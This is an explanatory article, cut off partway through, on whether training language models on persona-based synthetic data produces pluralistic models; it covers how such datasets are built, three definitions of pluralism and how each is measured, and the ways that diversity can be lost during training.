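# Does training on persona-diverse synthetic data produce pluralistic language models?

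## How persona-based synthetic data is made and used in training

A large language model predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible continuation of the words it is given. Companies turn the model into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers. People used to write most of these examples, but other language models now generate many of them. Developers call the generated examples synthetic data.

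A persona is a short description of a person's traits, background and beliefs. To make persona-based synthetic data, a developer puts a persona into a model's prompt so that the model answers as that person would. The answer is called a persona-conditioned response. The model that writes these responses is the teacher, and the model that later trains on them is the student. With a million personas, a teacher can produce a million answers to the same question, each at least nominally from a different point of view.

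Researchers who want models to serve people with conflicting values are interested in persona-based data. They call this goal pluralism and use the word in three senses. A model may set out the range of reasonable views in one answer, give the view of a particular group on request, or give each view as often as a population holds it. Whether a student model learns to do any of these from persona data depends partly on how developers make the data and which parts of it the student is trained on.

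### Training after pre-training

In pre-training, the first stage, a language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. The pre-trained model can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training then teaches it to answer them.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest form of post-training. The developer collects prompts, each with an example answer, and adjusts the model to make those answers more probable. In symbols, SFT minimises the average of −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the example answer y after the prompt x. This objective doesn't measure whether y is a good answer, so the model learns to reproduce whatever the examples contain.

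Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which someone, traditionally a human annotator, has marked one answer as better. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that the annotators' judgments become the "human preferences" that guide the rest of the process.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline. The older method first trains a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score, to score the better answer in each pair above the worse one. The language model then generates its own answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more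 probable, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. When the preferences come from people, this method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Both routes usually pool the pairs from many people. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* that standard methods therefore produce behaviour that follows the population average, even where individual preferences conflict.

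### Why developers use synthetic answers

*NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026), a paper on NVIDIA's open-source tool for generating data, gives the usual reasons for using synthetic data. Real data can be scarce, costly, sensitive or impossible to obtain, and a developer who generates data can also control its size and composition. This control matters most for pluralism. A developer can specify that three in ten answers come from personas in a minority group, whereas recruiting members of that group to write tens of thousands of answers would be slow and expensive.

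A language model given the same prompt repeatedly returns much the same text, and random sampling helps only a little. Generating a billion different maths problems therefore takes something like a billion different prompts, and earlier ways of varying prompts, which used a set of existing examples or a list of topics, run out long before that. *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by keeping the request the same and changing the persona in it. NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* describes the same difficulty from the developer's side, where a bare request for 10,000 customer queries yields variations on a handful of imagined customers.

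### The pipeline, step by step

Persona-based synthetic data in its present form dates from 2024, when Ge and colleagues at Tencent AI Lab released PersonaHub and a second group released a dataset called PERSONA. Later pipelines differ in scale and refinement but follow roughly the same steps.

**Choosing the personas.** Ge and colleagues built PersonaHub by giving a language model passages of web text and asking who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike each one. For example, a clinical guideline on injections for children produced a pediatric nurse. To include people who leave few traces online, the researchers then asked who has a close relationship with each persona, which led from the nurse to a chronically ill child. They repeated this expansion six times. After deleting near-duplicates, they had 1,015,863,523 personas, of which they first released 200,000. The full set is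 about 13% of the size of the world's population, but nothing in the procedure ties a group's share of PersonaHub to its share of any real population.

For *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) started from US census data instead. They sampled attributes from the Census Bureau's individual survey records and used GPT-4 to remove the roughly 8.5% of combinations that made no sense. They then added personality profiles, along with core values and quirks from a list they compiled by hand, and GPT-4 filled in the open-ended parts of each biography. The result was 1,586 personas whose demographics closely follow those of the United States.

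NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas* (June 2025) applies the census approach at a much larger scale. The pipeline draws scores on five personality traits, then samples a demographic record from a statistical model of census tables and similar sources, so that age, schooling, occupation and place go together as they do in real populations. One call to a language model turns the scores and record into a cultural background, skills, career goals and hobbies. Another writes nine short portraits of the same invented person, for instance as a worker, a patient or a traveller. The collection now covers seven countries and holds about 53 million personas, but that figure counts portraits. The US set has 1 million rows, which the collection page lists as 6 million personas.

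Grounding personas in census data determines how many of them are retired electricians, but the census doesn't collect opinions on questions such as assisted dying. None of the fields in NVIDIA's published design is a political or moral opinion. If a developer wants a persona's opinion, the teacher model has to generate it from what it has learned about people of that description.

**Prompting the teacher.** The prompts are short. *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) gives one that begins "Assume you are the following persona" and then asks for a response from that person's perspective. When a model was asked for the best day trips near San Francisco without a persona, it listed Napa Valley, Muir Woods and other usual places. When it was given the persona of a public-relations manager who works with influencers, it chose destinations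 for their content potential.

Personas can also be used in the prompt that generates the question, and much of the best-known persona data is made this way. For their main experiment, Ge and colleagues asked GPT-4 to create a maths problem for each of 1.09 million personas. A chemist persona leads to a problem about reaction rates, and a moving-company driver to one about fuel. They then had GPT-4o solve the problems as an ordinary helpful assistant, without a persona. *Tülu 3*, a 2024 report on the post-training of an open model, describes the same approach, using about 250,000 PersonaHub personas to generate prompts for instruction following, maths and coding. Data made this way contains many kinds of question, but all the answers come from one kind of respondent.

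Ge and colleagues found that even personas with a similarity score of 0.9 led to more varied maths problems, with similarity scores mostly between 0.6 and 0.75. But the problems varied in subject matter, and people do not disagree about the answers to maths problems. PersonaHub can also be used to generate opinions, and *Polypersona* (2025) used several thousand of its personas to produce survey responses.

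For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer stores each prompt with its answer. Preference training also needs a worse answer to each prompt. To build the PERSONA dataset, Castricato and colleagues took 8,011 questions that real people had put to chatbots in an earlier study, PRISM, and kept the 3,868 that GPT-4 judged controversial. They matched questions with personas at random, so that a model trained on the data could not learn to associate a topic with the kind of person who usually raises it. GPT-4 answered each question without seeing the persona, then read the persona and rewrote its answer to suit that person's values. The rewrite became the better answer and the original the worse one. The dataset has 200 pairs for each of 1,586 personas, or 317,200 in total, half for training and half for testing.

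So the rejected response in every pair is the generic answer. Training on these pairs moves the student model from that answer towards a given person's views, and no pair compares two people's views.

**Filtering.** Some checks are mechanical rules (length, format, duplicates), and others use a language model as a judge. The tool that Greco and colleagues describe stores failed records separately, along with the reasons they failed. To check its data, PERSONA had GPT-4 play each persona and choose between the two answers, and GPT-4 preferred the rewrite 96% of the time. That is weak evidence, since GPT-4 had written the rewrite to please that persona. Castricato and colleagues also recruited 80 people to imitate 20 of the personas, and reported that GPT-4's choices mostly agreed with theirs at a Cohen's kappa of 0.6 to 0.8 (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect). Because the participants were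 also playing a part, their agreement with GPT-4 probably means that they share its idea of how such a person would choose, but it doesn't show how people who actually fit the description would choose.

The last step is to train the student model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning or preference training. Ge and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a small open model, on 1.07 million of their maths problems, and it then solved 64.9% of MATH, a standard benchmark of competition problems. The developer's own instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-7B scored 49.6%, though that figure may rest on a different grading method. This is a good result for maths skill, but MATH doesn't measure whose opinions the student would express.

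Xuan and colleagues address individual differences more directly. They simulated a week of daily life for each of 1,000 personas from a census-aligned pool, then trained a smart assistant on the personas' preferences about when and how it should interrupt them. Participants in a follow-up study of 34 people reported more satisfaction and trust as the assistant continued to adapt to each of them, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the persona data alone.

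### Labelled and stripped data

After the teacher has answered, the developer decides whether to keep the persona in the training prompt. In labelled data, the student is trained on the persona description, followed by the question and the answer. Stripped data contain only the question and the answer. The teacher's answers may be the same in both cases.

PERSONA is labelled, with each record containing the persona, the question and the two answers in order of preference. A developer could strip the data by deleting the persona field, but nobody can reliably recover the personas from stripped data.

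The maths data from PersonaHub are stripped of personas unusually thoroughly, because GPT-4o wrote the solutions without seeing the personas. Survey answers generated from the same personas could be used in training with or without the persona included.

Nemotron-Personas contains no answers, so whether the resulting training data are labelled or stripped depends on how a developer uses the personas. To make training data for tool use, NVIDIA gives the persona to a second language model that plays the user. The persona reaches the assistant side only through what this simulated user writes, so these data are in effect stripped. For the instruction-following and chat data behind its Japanese model, NVIDIA used personas to generate both the prompts and the assistant's responses. Such data are labelled if the persona description stays in the training prompt and stripped if it does not.

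The clearest case of deliberately removing personas from the training data is *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), which rewrote the user's side of existing conversations in the style of synthetic personas and produced about 1.24 million conversations in 85 languages. The teacher saw the persona in a system prompt (hidden instructions that come before the conversation) while it wrote the assistant's replies, but the researchers did not save that prompt. They wanted the student to pick up on how a user writes rather than depend on a biography that a deployed assistant would rarely have.

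Their design also shows that stripping the persona can leave clues to it. Spelling, slang and mixed languages remain in the user's messages, and a student model can use them to guess who is asking. These clues are absent if every persona receives the identical question.

### A running example

In this example with invented numbers, a developer writes 1,000 personas, 70% in group A and 30% in group B. The teacher model is asked, as each persona, whether a doctor may help a dying patient die if the patient asks. It says yes 90% of the time as a member of group A and 20% of the time as a member of group B.

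| | Personas | Yes | No | Share saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 700 | 630 | 70 | 90% |
| Group B | 300 | 60 | 240 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 690 | 310 | 69% |

The overall share is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. It describes neither group well, and it depends on the 70:30 split, which the developer chose. With equal groups, the same answers would have given 0.55.

In the labelled version of these data, each of the 1,000 examples includes its persona, so the student can learn that the yes answers come mostly from A and the no answers mostly from B. In the stripped version, the same question appears 1,000 times, followed by yes 690 times and no 310 times, and nothing in the prompt indicates which answer will follow. The developer could also make preference pairs by marking each persona's own answer as the better one, which would give 690 pairs favouring yes and 310 favouring no.

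How does a student model trained on these answers respond to the question when prompted to answer as a member of group A, as a member of group B, and with no persona?

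## Three meanings of a pluralistic model and how each is measured

The criteria for a successful reply depend on what the developer wants the student model for. A patient who asks a chatbot about assisted dying probably needs more than a bare yes or no. A researcher who uses the model to simulate survey respondents wants bare yes-or-no answers in the right proportions. In *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguished three such aims and gave them the names that much of the later literature uses: Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism.

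### The three definitions on the running example

An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question in a single reply. The set of reasonable answers is the question's Overton window, named after the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. They call it reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a sizeable part of the population would agree with it. Developers may rule out some answers on other grounds, such as safety. In the running example, the student succeeds if one reply explains why some people think a doctor may help a dying patient die and why others disagree. The ideal reply would be the same if opinion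 were split 55:45 instead of 69:31.

A steerably pluralistic model answers a question in a way that faithfully reflects a given attribute, such as a culture, a school of thought or a value. Sorensen and colleagues point out that an ethical theory may allow only one faithful answer to a dilemma, whereas members of a population may disagree. Group A in the running example is a population. A student that always says yes when answering as a member of group A gives the majority view but leaves out the one member in ten who disagrees. The stricter standard requires the student to say yes 90% of the time as a member of group A and 20% of the time as a member of group B.

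A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a reference population does. If 69% of that population answers yes to a question, the student succeeds when about 690 of every 1,000 replies sampled without a persona in the prompt say yes. Individual replies don't have to mention that anyone disagrees.

A student can meet any one of these standards and fail the other two:

| Invented student | Overton | Steerable | Distributional |
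|---|---|---|---|
| Sets out both sides every time, whatever the prompt | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Says yes 90% of the time as group A and 20% as group B, but always yes with no persona | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Says yes 69% of the time, whatever the prompt | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

### Coverage and validity

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey, gives two ratios for Overton pluralism. Let H be the set of views people hold on a question and M the set of views in the model's reply.

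Coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

Validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

Suppose interviews find four positions on assisted dying: allow it for the terminally ill, allow it for anyone in unbearable pain, forbid it because killing is always wrong, and forbid it because patients may feel pressure to accept. A model's reply includes the first and third positions and one that no interviewee held. It includes two of the four interview positions, so its coverage is 2/4 = 0.5. Two of its three positions came up in the interviews, so its validity is 2/3 ≈ 0.67. A developer needs both numbers because a model could reach full coverage by listing twenty positions that include all four, but its validity would then be 4/20 = 0.2.

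Building H and matching views to it are harder than the arithmetic. People phrase the same position in many ways, so paraphrases have to be merged and each sentence in a reply matched to a view. Researchers often give that job to a language model, and Wu and Bodhwani advise checking its decisions against human ones, especially for views that the judging model rarely encounters. Sorensen and colleagues suggest building H by surveying people, clustering their answers and then polling again to find which clusters enough people consider reasonable. The result depends heavily on the threshold for "enough". In the running example, both answers belong in the window if the threshold is 25% support, but a 35% threshold excludes the no answer, so a reply that gives only the case for yes has perfect coverage.

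*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* applies a coverage score of this kind to eight existing models and reports average scores between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1.

### Distance from a population

For distributional pluralism, the usual starting point is the total variation distance between the model's answer shares P and the population's answer shares Q:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, summed over the possible answers y

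This equals the amount of probability that would have to move between answers to make the two sets of shares match. A student that always answers yes has completely mode-collapsed, yet its distance from the running example's population is ½(|1 − 0.69| + |0 − 0.31|) = 0.31, less than a third of the maximum of 1.

The distance can also be small when a model loses a minority view. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that splits 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, and a model that splits 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives an answer that one person in ten holds. They recommend reporting lost answers separately.

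Total variation distance ignores the order of the answers, and many survey questions have an order. Take a four-point scale from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose" on which people split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. One model moves 20 points from "strongly support" to "support", and another moves the same 20 points to "strongly oppose". Both are at a total variation distance of 0.2, although the second error is plainly worse. The Wasserstein distance (strictly, the 1-Wasserstein distance) multiplies the probability moved by how far it has to move. For N ordered options it is

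W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

where F(k) is the share of answers at option k or earlier. The two models score 0.2 and 0.6. As *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, measures without this property treat a slip from "strongly agree" to "agree" like a slip to "strongly disagree". The largest possible value is N − 1, so *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) divides by it and reports alignment as 1 − W/(N − 1), averaged over questions. On that scale, the two models score 0.93 and 0.80.

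Some studies use the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. It starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)), which becomes infinite if Q gives no probability to an answer that P includes. Comparing both sets of shares with their average, R = ½(P + Q), avoids the problem:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖R) + ½ KL(Q‖R)

Jensen-Shannon divergence has a maximum of 1 with base-2 logarithms and about 0.69 with natural logarithms, so a reported value means little unless the paper gives the base. Like total variation distance, it does not depend on the order of the answers.

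If a population's opinions are spread almost evenly, all these measures also give a high score to any model that spreads its answers almost evenly, even if its training data contained nothing about those people. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared an open model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, with 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey. When the model was not told to answer as a particular country, its answers matched Mongolia's second best, although its training data contain almost no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues attribute the high rank to Mongolia's nearly uniform answers.

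Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, therefore report baselines next to their score. The score is the total variation distance, averaged over questions within each group and then over groups:

A = (1/|G|) Σ_g (1/|Q|) Σ_q TV(y_gq, ŷ_gq)

G is the set of groups, Q now stands for the set of questions, and y_gq and ŷ_gq are the group's and the model's answer shares on one question. Lower scores are better. A uniform distribution over the options scored 0.363, and the best model of 2024 scored 0.226. Meister and colleagues also asked crowd workers to guess how groups would answer two of the three question sets. The workers scored 0.250 and GPT-4 scored 0.204. Beating the workers is a modest achievement, since people are poor at guessing what their political opponents think.

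### Fidelity to a persona or group

To measure steering, Wu and Bodhwani compare the model with and without the instruction. Let P₀ be its answer shares with no persona, P_g its shares when prompted to answer as group g, H_g the shares among real members of the group, and D any of the distances above:

Δ_g = D(P₀, H_g) − D(P_g, H_g)

A positive Δ means that the instruction moved the model closer to the group, not just away from its default. Suppose a student says yes 69% of the time by default, which is 0.49 away from group B's 20%, and 35% of the time when prompted as a member of group B. The distance falls to 0.15, so Δ is 0.34. Δ would also be 0.34 if the prompted student said yes only 5% of the time, because 5% is also 0.15 away from 20%. Δ therefore can't distinguish a student that compresses the difference between the groups from one that exaggerates group B into a caricature.

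The gap between groups distinguishes the compressing student from the caricaturing one. People in groups A and B are 0.7 apart. If the compressing student says yes 75% of the time as group A, its groups are 0.4 apart, which is 57% of the real gap. If the caricaturing student always says yes as group A, its groups are 0.95 apart, or 136%. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for six American groups on 59 survey questions about economics, using three base models, which have had only pre-training, and their post-trained versions. The base models shrank the gaps between groups to about 70% of their real size, and the post-trained models roughly doubled them. None of the models had trained on persona data, so these figures describe what persona prompting alone produces.

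Wu and Bodhwani add controls requiring that the effect persist when the instruction is reworded and that the student's answers stay nearly the same on questions where the groups hardly differ. A model that gives different answers for men and women on a question where they don't disagree is responding to the label rather than to evidence about the group. If the attribute is a value or a role, there may be no survey to compare with, and Sorensen and colleagues propose using human raters or a reward model for that particular value. The result then depends on how accurately the raters or the reward model capture what the value implies.

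### Whose views count as correct

Every formula in the last two subsections includes the views of some population. Wu and Bodhwani argue mainly that a claim to pluralism is incomplete until it names that population, which could be everyone in a sample, a country or region, or a subgroup defined by attributes such as age or religion. Only 29 of the 70 works they reviewed paired a kind of pluralism with a reference to real people that met their criteria, though some of the others are only loosely related to the subject.

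The choice matters because a match with the whole says nothing about its parts. If the groups do not overlap and together make up the whole, the overall share is a weighted average of the group shares:

H(y) = Σ_g w_g H_g(y)

Many sets of group answers produce the same average. In Wu and Bodhwani's invented example, two groups of equal size answer a two-option question, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second choose option A. A model reverses these shares, choosing A 20% of the time for the first group and 80% for the second. The overall share is 50% for both people and the model, so the overall distance is 0, but the distance for each group is |0.8 − 0.2| = 0.6. Meister and colleagues would score this model 0.6 because they measure each group's distance before averaging.

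Reversing the two groups' answers leaves the overall distance at exactly 0 only if the groups are the same size, but ignoring the persona can do so with groups of any size. In the running example, a student that ignores the persona and says yes 69% of the time to every prompt has an overall distance of 0. Its distance is 0.21 from group A and 0.49 from group B, the smaller group.

The 1,000 personas are not a reference population in Wu and Bodhwani's sense, because the developer chose the 70:30 split and the teacher model wrote the answers. A student that says yes 69% of the time has reproduced its training data, so the training worked as intended. If a survey then found that 55% of real people say yes, the student would be at a distance of 0 from the data and 0.14 from the public. Wu and Bodhwani accept that synthetic profiles are useful for testing whether a developer can control a model,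 but invented people, however plausible or numerous, do not show how common a view is. Census-based personas have the same limit, since a teacher model still supplies their opinions.

Survey estimates also have sampling error. If 10 of the 50 respondents in a subgroup say yes, the estimate of 20% has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, so a model's estimate of 25% may be at least as close to the truth as the survey's. Dividing people into smaller groups increases this error because each group has fewer respondents.

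### Three ways to read a model's distribution

A survey records one answer from each of many people, which gives the share of people who chose each answer. Researchers obtain comparable shares from a model in three main ways, and the results can differ for the same model.

One way to measure how a model distributes its answers is to show it a question with lettered options and read off the probabilities it gives to "A", "B" and so on as the next token (a word or piece of a word). This takes a single pass through the model, but many commercial services do not reveal the full probabilities. Another way is to ask the question many times and count the answers, which is more precise with more samples. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) draws five samples, so it can only measure shares in multiples of 20% and would never report 69%, even for a model that gave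 an answer exactly 69% of the time. A third way is to ask the model what percentage of the group would choose each option. The same paper asks three times and averages the replies.

Meister and colleagues told models a biased coin's probability of heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The next-token probabilities were far off, but the results were much closer when the models wrote out a run of 30 flips or stated the probabilities. The pattern also held for survey questions, where GPT-4 scored 0.550 by token probabilities, 0.278 by writing a run of 30 answers and 0.229 by stating the share of each answer (lower is better). An even spread across the answers would have scored better than 0.550. Meister and colleagues call the relative difference between the last two scores the knowledge-to-simulation gap, defined as A(run of answers)/A(stated shares) − 1. It ranged from 9% for GPT-3.5 to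 44% for Anthropic's Opus.

Later work has similar findings. In *SimBench* (2025), stated shares were more accurate than token probabilities for every instruction-tuned model, while token probabilities worked reasonably well for base models. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found stated shares generally more accurate than repeated sampling, although models that did well by one method tended to do well by the other. Liu and colleagues prompted three models to predict particular groups' answers to the World Values Survey. On 37% of questions, the answer with the largest stated share differed from the answer with the highest token probability. For travel destinations, *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.61 to 0.64 between repeated single choices and stated shares, which is large whether calculated with base-2 or natural logarithms.

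Token probabilities and repeated sampling should agree, since sampling draws from those probabilities. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that they tracked each other closely on fixed-option questions from the World Values Survey. But models are sensitive to the order and lettering of the options, so Grief-Albert and colleagues had models answer in their own words and used another model to assign each reply to an option. That judge agreed with a human expert only moderately well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.66), so the method avoids errors from order and lettering but introduces errors in classifying replies.

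Their results show why the choice matters when testing a trained student. Qwen3-14B, an open model, had an average total variation distance from survey respondents of 0.458 when it answered as individuals and 0.213 when it stated the shares. The figures for its base version were 0.263 and 0.236. Post-training had slightly improved the model's stated shares but moved its individual answers much further from those of the respondents.

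Sorensen and colleagues define distributional pluralism by how likely a model is to give each response, so sampling its answers is the direct test. A student model could correctly state a 69:31 split between yes and no and still answer yes to every user. Sampling settings also matter, because greedy decoding always outputs the most probable token, so a student that gives yes a probability of 0.69 would answer yes every time.

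### Which kind suits a moral question

Engelmann and Movva (2025), in *LLMs' Pluralistic Compatibility*, ask developers to say why pluralism matters for their application. Few people dispute that a model used to simulate a survey should match the population. This is less clear for moral advice, because a distributionally pluralistic chatbot would in effect choose its answer at random, in proportion to how common each view is. In the running example, a user would have a 69% chance of hearing that a doctor may help and a 31% chance of hearing that a doctor may not. Someone who asked ten times would have about a 98% chance of hearing "may not" at least once.

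There is a case for randomness in a model's choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares models with people on choosing which patient should receive a transplant. It holds that when a single system handles many cases, its choices should match the spread of human judgments, and it finds that models settle on one verdict where people persistently disagree. If one model replaced many human judges, a patient whom 31% of judges would have favoured might lose every time. People also sometimes prefer chance when they make such choices themselves. Participants in *Indecision Modeling* (2020) often preferred to flip a coin in similar dilemmas, perhaps because they thought it fair or because it spared them a hard decision.

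The Random Dictator rule formalizes this idea for an agent that is unsure which moral theory is right. The agent picks one theory at random, with a probability equal to its confidence in that theory, and obeys it. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) describes the rule as the only random voting system that satisfies a well-known set of axioms, but identifies two problems. First, the rule cannot choose a compromise that almost satisfies every theory unless some theory ranks that compromise first. Second, over many draws, the agent is likely to obey even a theory it has little confidence in. If a theory that holds 1% of the agent's confidence favours a drastic act, the chance that it wins at least one of 500 independent draws is over 99%.

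A chatbot's users also don't see that a sampled verdict is random. Unlike someone who agrees to settle a dilemma by lot, they receive what looks like considered advice. According to *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), ChatGPT's advice in moral dilemmas is effectively random, yet it moves users' judgments about as much as human advice does. Sorensen and colleagues don't recommend random verdicts for advice. They propose distributional pluralism mainly for simulating and studying populations, and they warn that a model that matches a population will voice harmful opinions as often as the population holds them. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that power and institutions shape which opinions people express, and that developers shouldn't give weight to every preference just because someone expressed it.

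Sorensen and colleagues suggest Overton pluralism for advice, and there is some evidence that users accept it. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed 7,434 Americans replies to questions on 20 contested issues. Some replies argued one side, and others gave each side a short paragraph and closed by acknowledging reasonable disagreement. Approval of the two-sided replies differed by less than 5% on average between the opposing camps, and was less than 10% lower than approval of replies that took the reader's own side. But approval does not show that a reply is accurate, and Stray and colleagues deliberately chose issues that depend on values rather than facts.

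The standard objection is false balance, which *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes as presenting a consensus view and a fringe view as equally valid. *MODS* (2025), which describes a system for summarising debates, gives the example of whether the earth is flat, a question that doesn't call for both sides. The validity ratio does not exclude the flat-earth view, because some people do hold it. The requirement that answers be reasonable does exclude it, but somebody has to judge what is reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a reply could also state how much support each view has, though they add that models do this poorly. Assisted dying is an easier case, because the disagreement is mostly about values and both sides have many supporters.

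Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, think this filter should come first. They argue that developers should aim for competence within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and allow pluralism only among values that respect those limits, because the values people hold often include tolerance of bribery or attachment to false beliefs. Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer already permits such restrictions, so the disagreement is about how much the restrictions should exclude and who decides.

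With steerable pluralism, the user chooses the perspective, so the model doesn't have to pick one at random or balance several in one answer. The main risk of this approach is stereotyping. Meister and colleagues prompted models to answer as Democrats how likely they were to read various books. The models chose "very likely" 25% of the time and "very unlikely" 13% of the time, while actual Democrats chose them 12% and 33% of the time. Giving the models a few real survey results for the group greatly reduced the error. On a moral question, a stereotype hides a group's dissenters. If the student always says no when it answers as a member of group B, it misreports the views of the 60 personas in 300 who said yes, and a user trying to understand group B would wrongly conclude that all its members agree.

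## The argument that diverse data makes a diverse model, and four ways it can fail

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a student model to reproduce its examples. If the examples come from personas who disagree, the student's answers should show the same disagreement. This is the simplest case for training on persona data, and it depends on four premises:

1. The persona data contains real disagreement, so the personas give different answers and differ in the ways that real people do.
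2. The training objective fits that disagreement, so the student's answers to the training questions vary as the data do.
3. What the student learns carries over to questions and personas outside the training data.
4. Later training and the way developers sample answers leave the disagreement intact.

Partial failures compound. If each of the four steps kept 80% of the difference between two groups, about 41% (0.8⁴) would remain, and the 70-point gap in the running example would shrink to about 29 points.

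### What would refute each premise

The premise about the data fails if the teacher gives much the same answer as every persona, or if its personas differ in ways that people don't. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, show how to check. They had language models turn each respondent's answers to a large international values survey into better and worse replies to everyday dilemmas. They trained a classifier to guess which of five countries a respondent came from. It was right 89.4% of the time from the survey answers and 78.0% from the synthetic replies, against 20% for random guessing. The conversion therefore lost some of the differences between countries but kept most of them.

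A teacher could get high accuracy on this test by giving everyone in Japan the same stereotyped answer, which would make Japan easy to guess. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compared how much people within each country differed before and after the conversion, and found a mismatch of only about 5% of the average difference. Both checks start from real people's answers, so a developer can't run them on invented personas.

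Preference data can also miss disagreement because people can only choose among the answers they are offered. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that standard training methods could not learn people's varied preferences when the candidate answers were sampled independently from a model, because the candidates did not cover enough different values. Asking one model for four answers with diverse values in a single prompt worked much better than sampling separately from 21 models.

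The premise about the objective would be false if a student trained on plenty of persona data still answered the training questions in different proportions from the data. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found the opposite for supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large surveys and measured how often two replies to the same prompt matched. Before fine-tuning, replies from three of the models typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's answers did. With enough data, all four models came close to the human rate on all three surveys.

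Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the difference between the two rates of coincidence is at most √KL(p‖q), where p is the distribution that produced the data and q is the model's distribution. A model that fits its data almost perfectly therefore can't be much more or less varied than the data.

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) report less favourable results in *Aligned but Flattened*. They fine-tuned six models on survey answers labelled with each respondent's country and background. The models' answers moved closer to people's, but the differences between cultures fell to less than a third of the human level. Too little data is one possible explanation, since the training set had only 20 respondents per country and the models saw it once. The two studies also measured different things, since a model's replies to one prompt can vary as they should even when its replies to different personas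 are too similar. For preference training, *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that RLHF greatly over-represents the majority when people's preferences conflict. Whether the premise holds may therefore depend on the training objective.

The premise about new questions and personas fails if the student's answers vary on the training questions but not elsewhere. Wu and Bodhwani point out that holding back questions, groups, combinations of attributes or later survey years tests a different ability in each case. A student that answers well as a young person and as a woman may still answer badly as a young woman. Two test sets can also draw on the same survey, so a supposedly new question may be one the student has already seen.

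To avoid that overlap, Agarwal and colleagues trained on the values survey and tested on dilemmas based on GLOBE, a separate study of more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. Training reduced the error by up to 27.7% compared with strong baselines. But they trained a separate model for each country and compared its average scores with the country's. Their result shows that values can carry over to new questions, but it doesn't show that a single student model can carry over disagreement.

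The last premise fails if the student reproduces the disagreement after persona training but loses it in later stages. Developers can check for this by asking the same questions after every stage of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two models, Think and Instruct, that went through the same three stages. Think lost its variety during supervised fine-tuning, while Instruct kept some until DPO narrowed it sharply. The paper links the early loss to training on answers from only two related teachers, and recommends using answers from several models with different training. PERSONA does not meet that standard, because GPT-4 wrote every answer in it, however many personas it contains. The paper also cautions that varied wording does not guarantee varied opinions.

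Sampling can distort the answers of even a perfectly trained student. Developers usually set a temperature, T, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a student has learned the running example exactly and answers yes or no with a single token. At a temperature of 0.7, it answers yes 76% of the time without a persona, instead of 69%. It answers yes 96% of the time as group A and 12% as group B, so the gap between the groups grows from 70 points to 84.

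### Four failures that people call averaging

A common worry about training on many people's answers is that the student model will average them. "Average" can mean several things, and *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) notes that the technical term, "mode collapse", now covers a wide range of phenomena. At least four failures need separate names, because they produce different answers and need different tests.

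In mode collapse, the student almost always gives the most common answer. In the running example, it always says yes, and the 310 no answers disappear.

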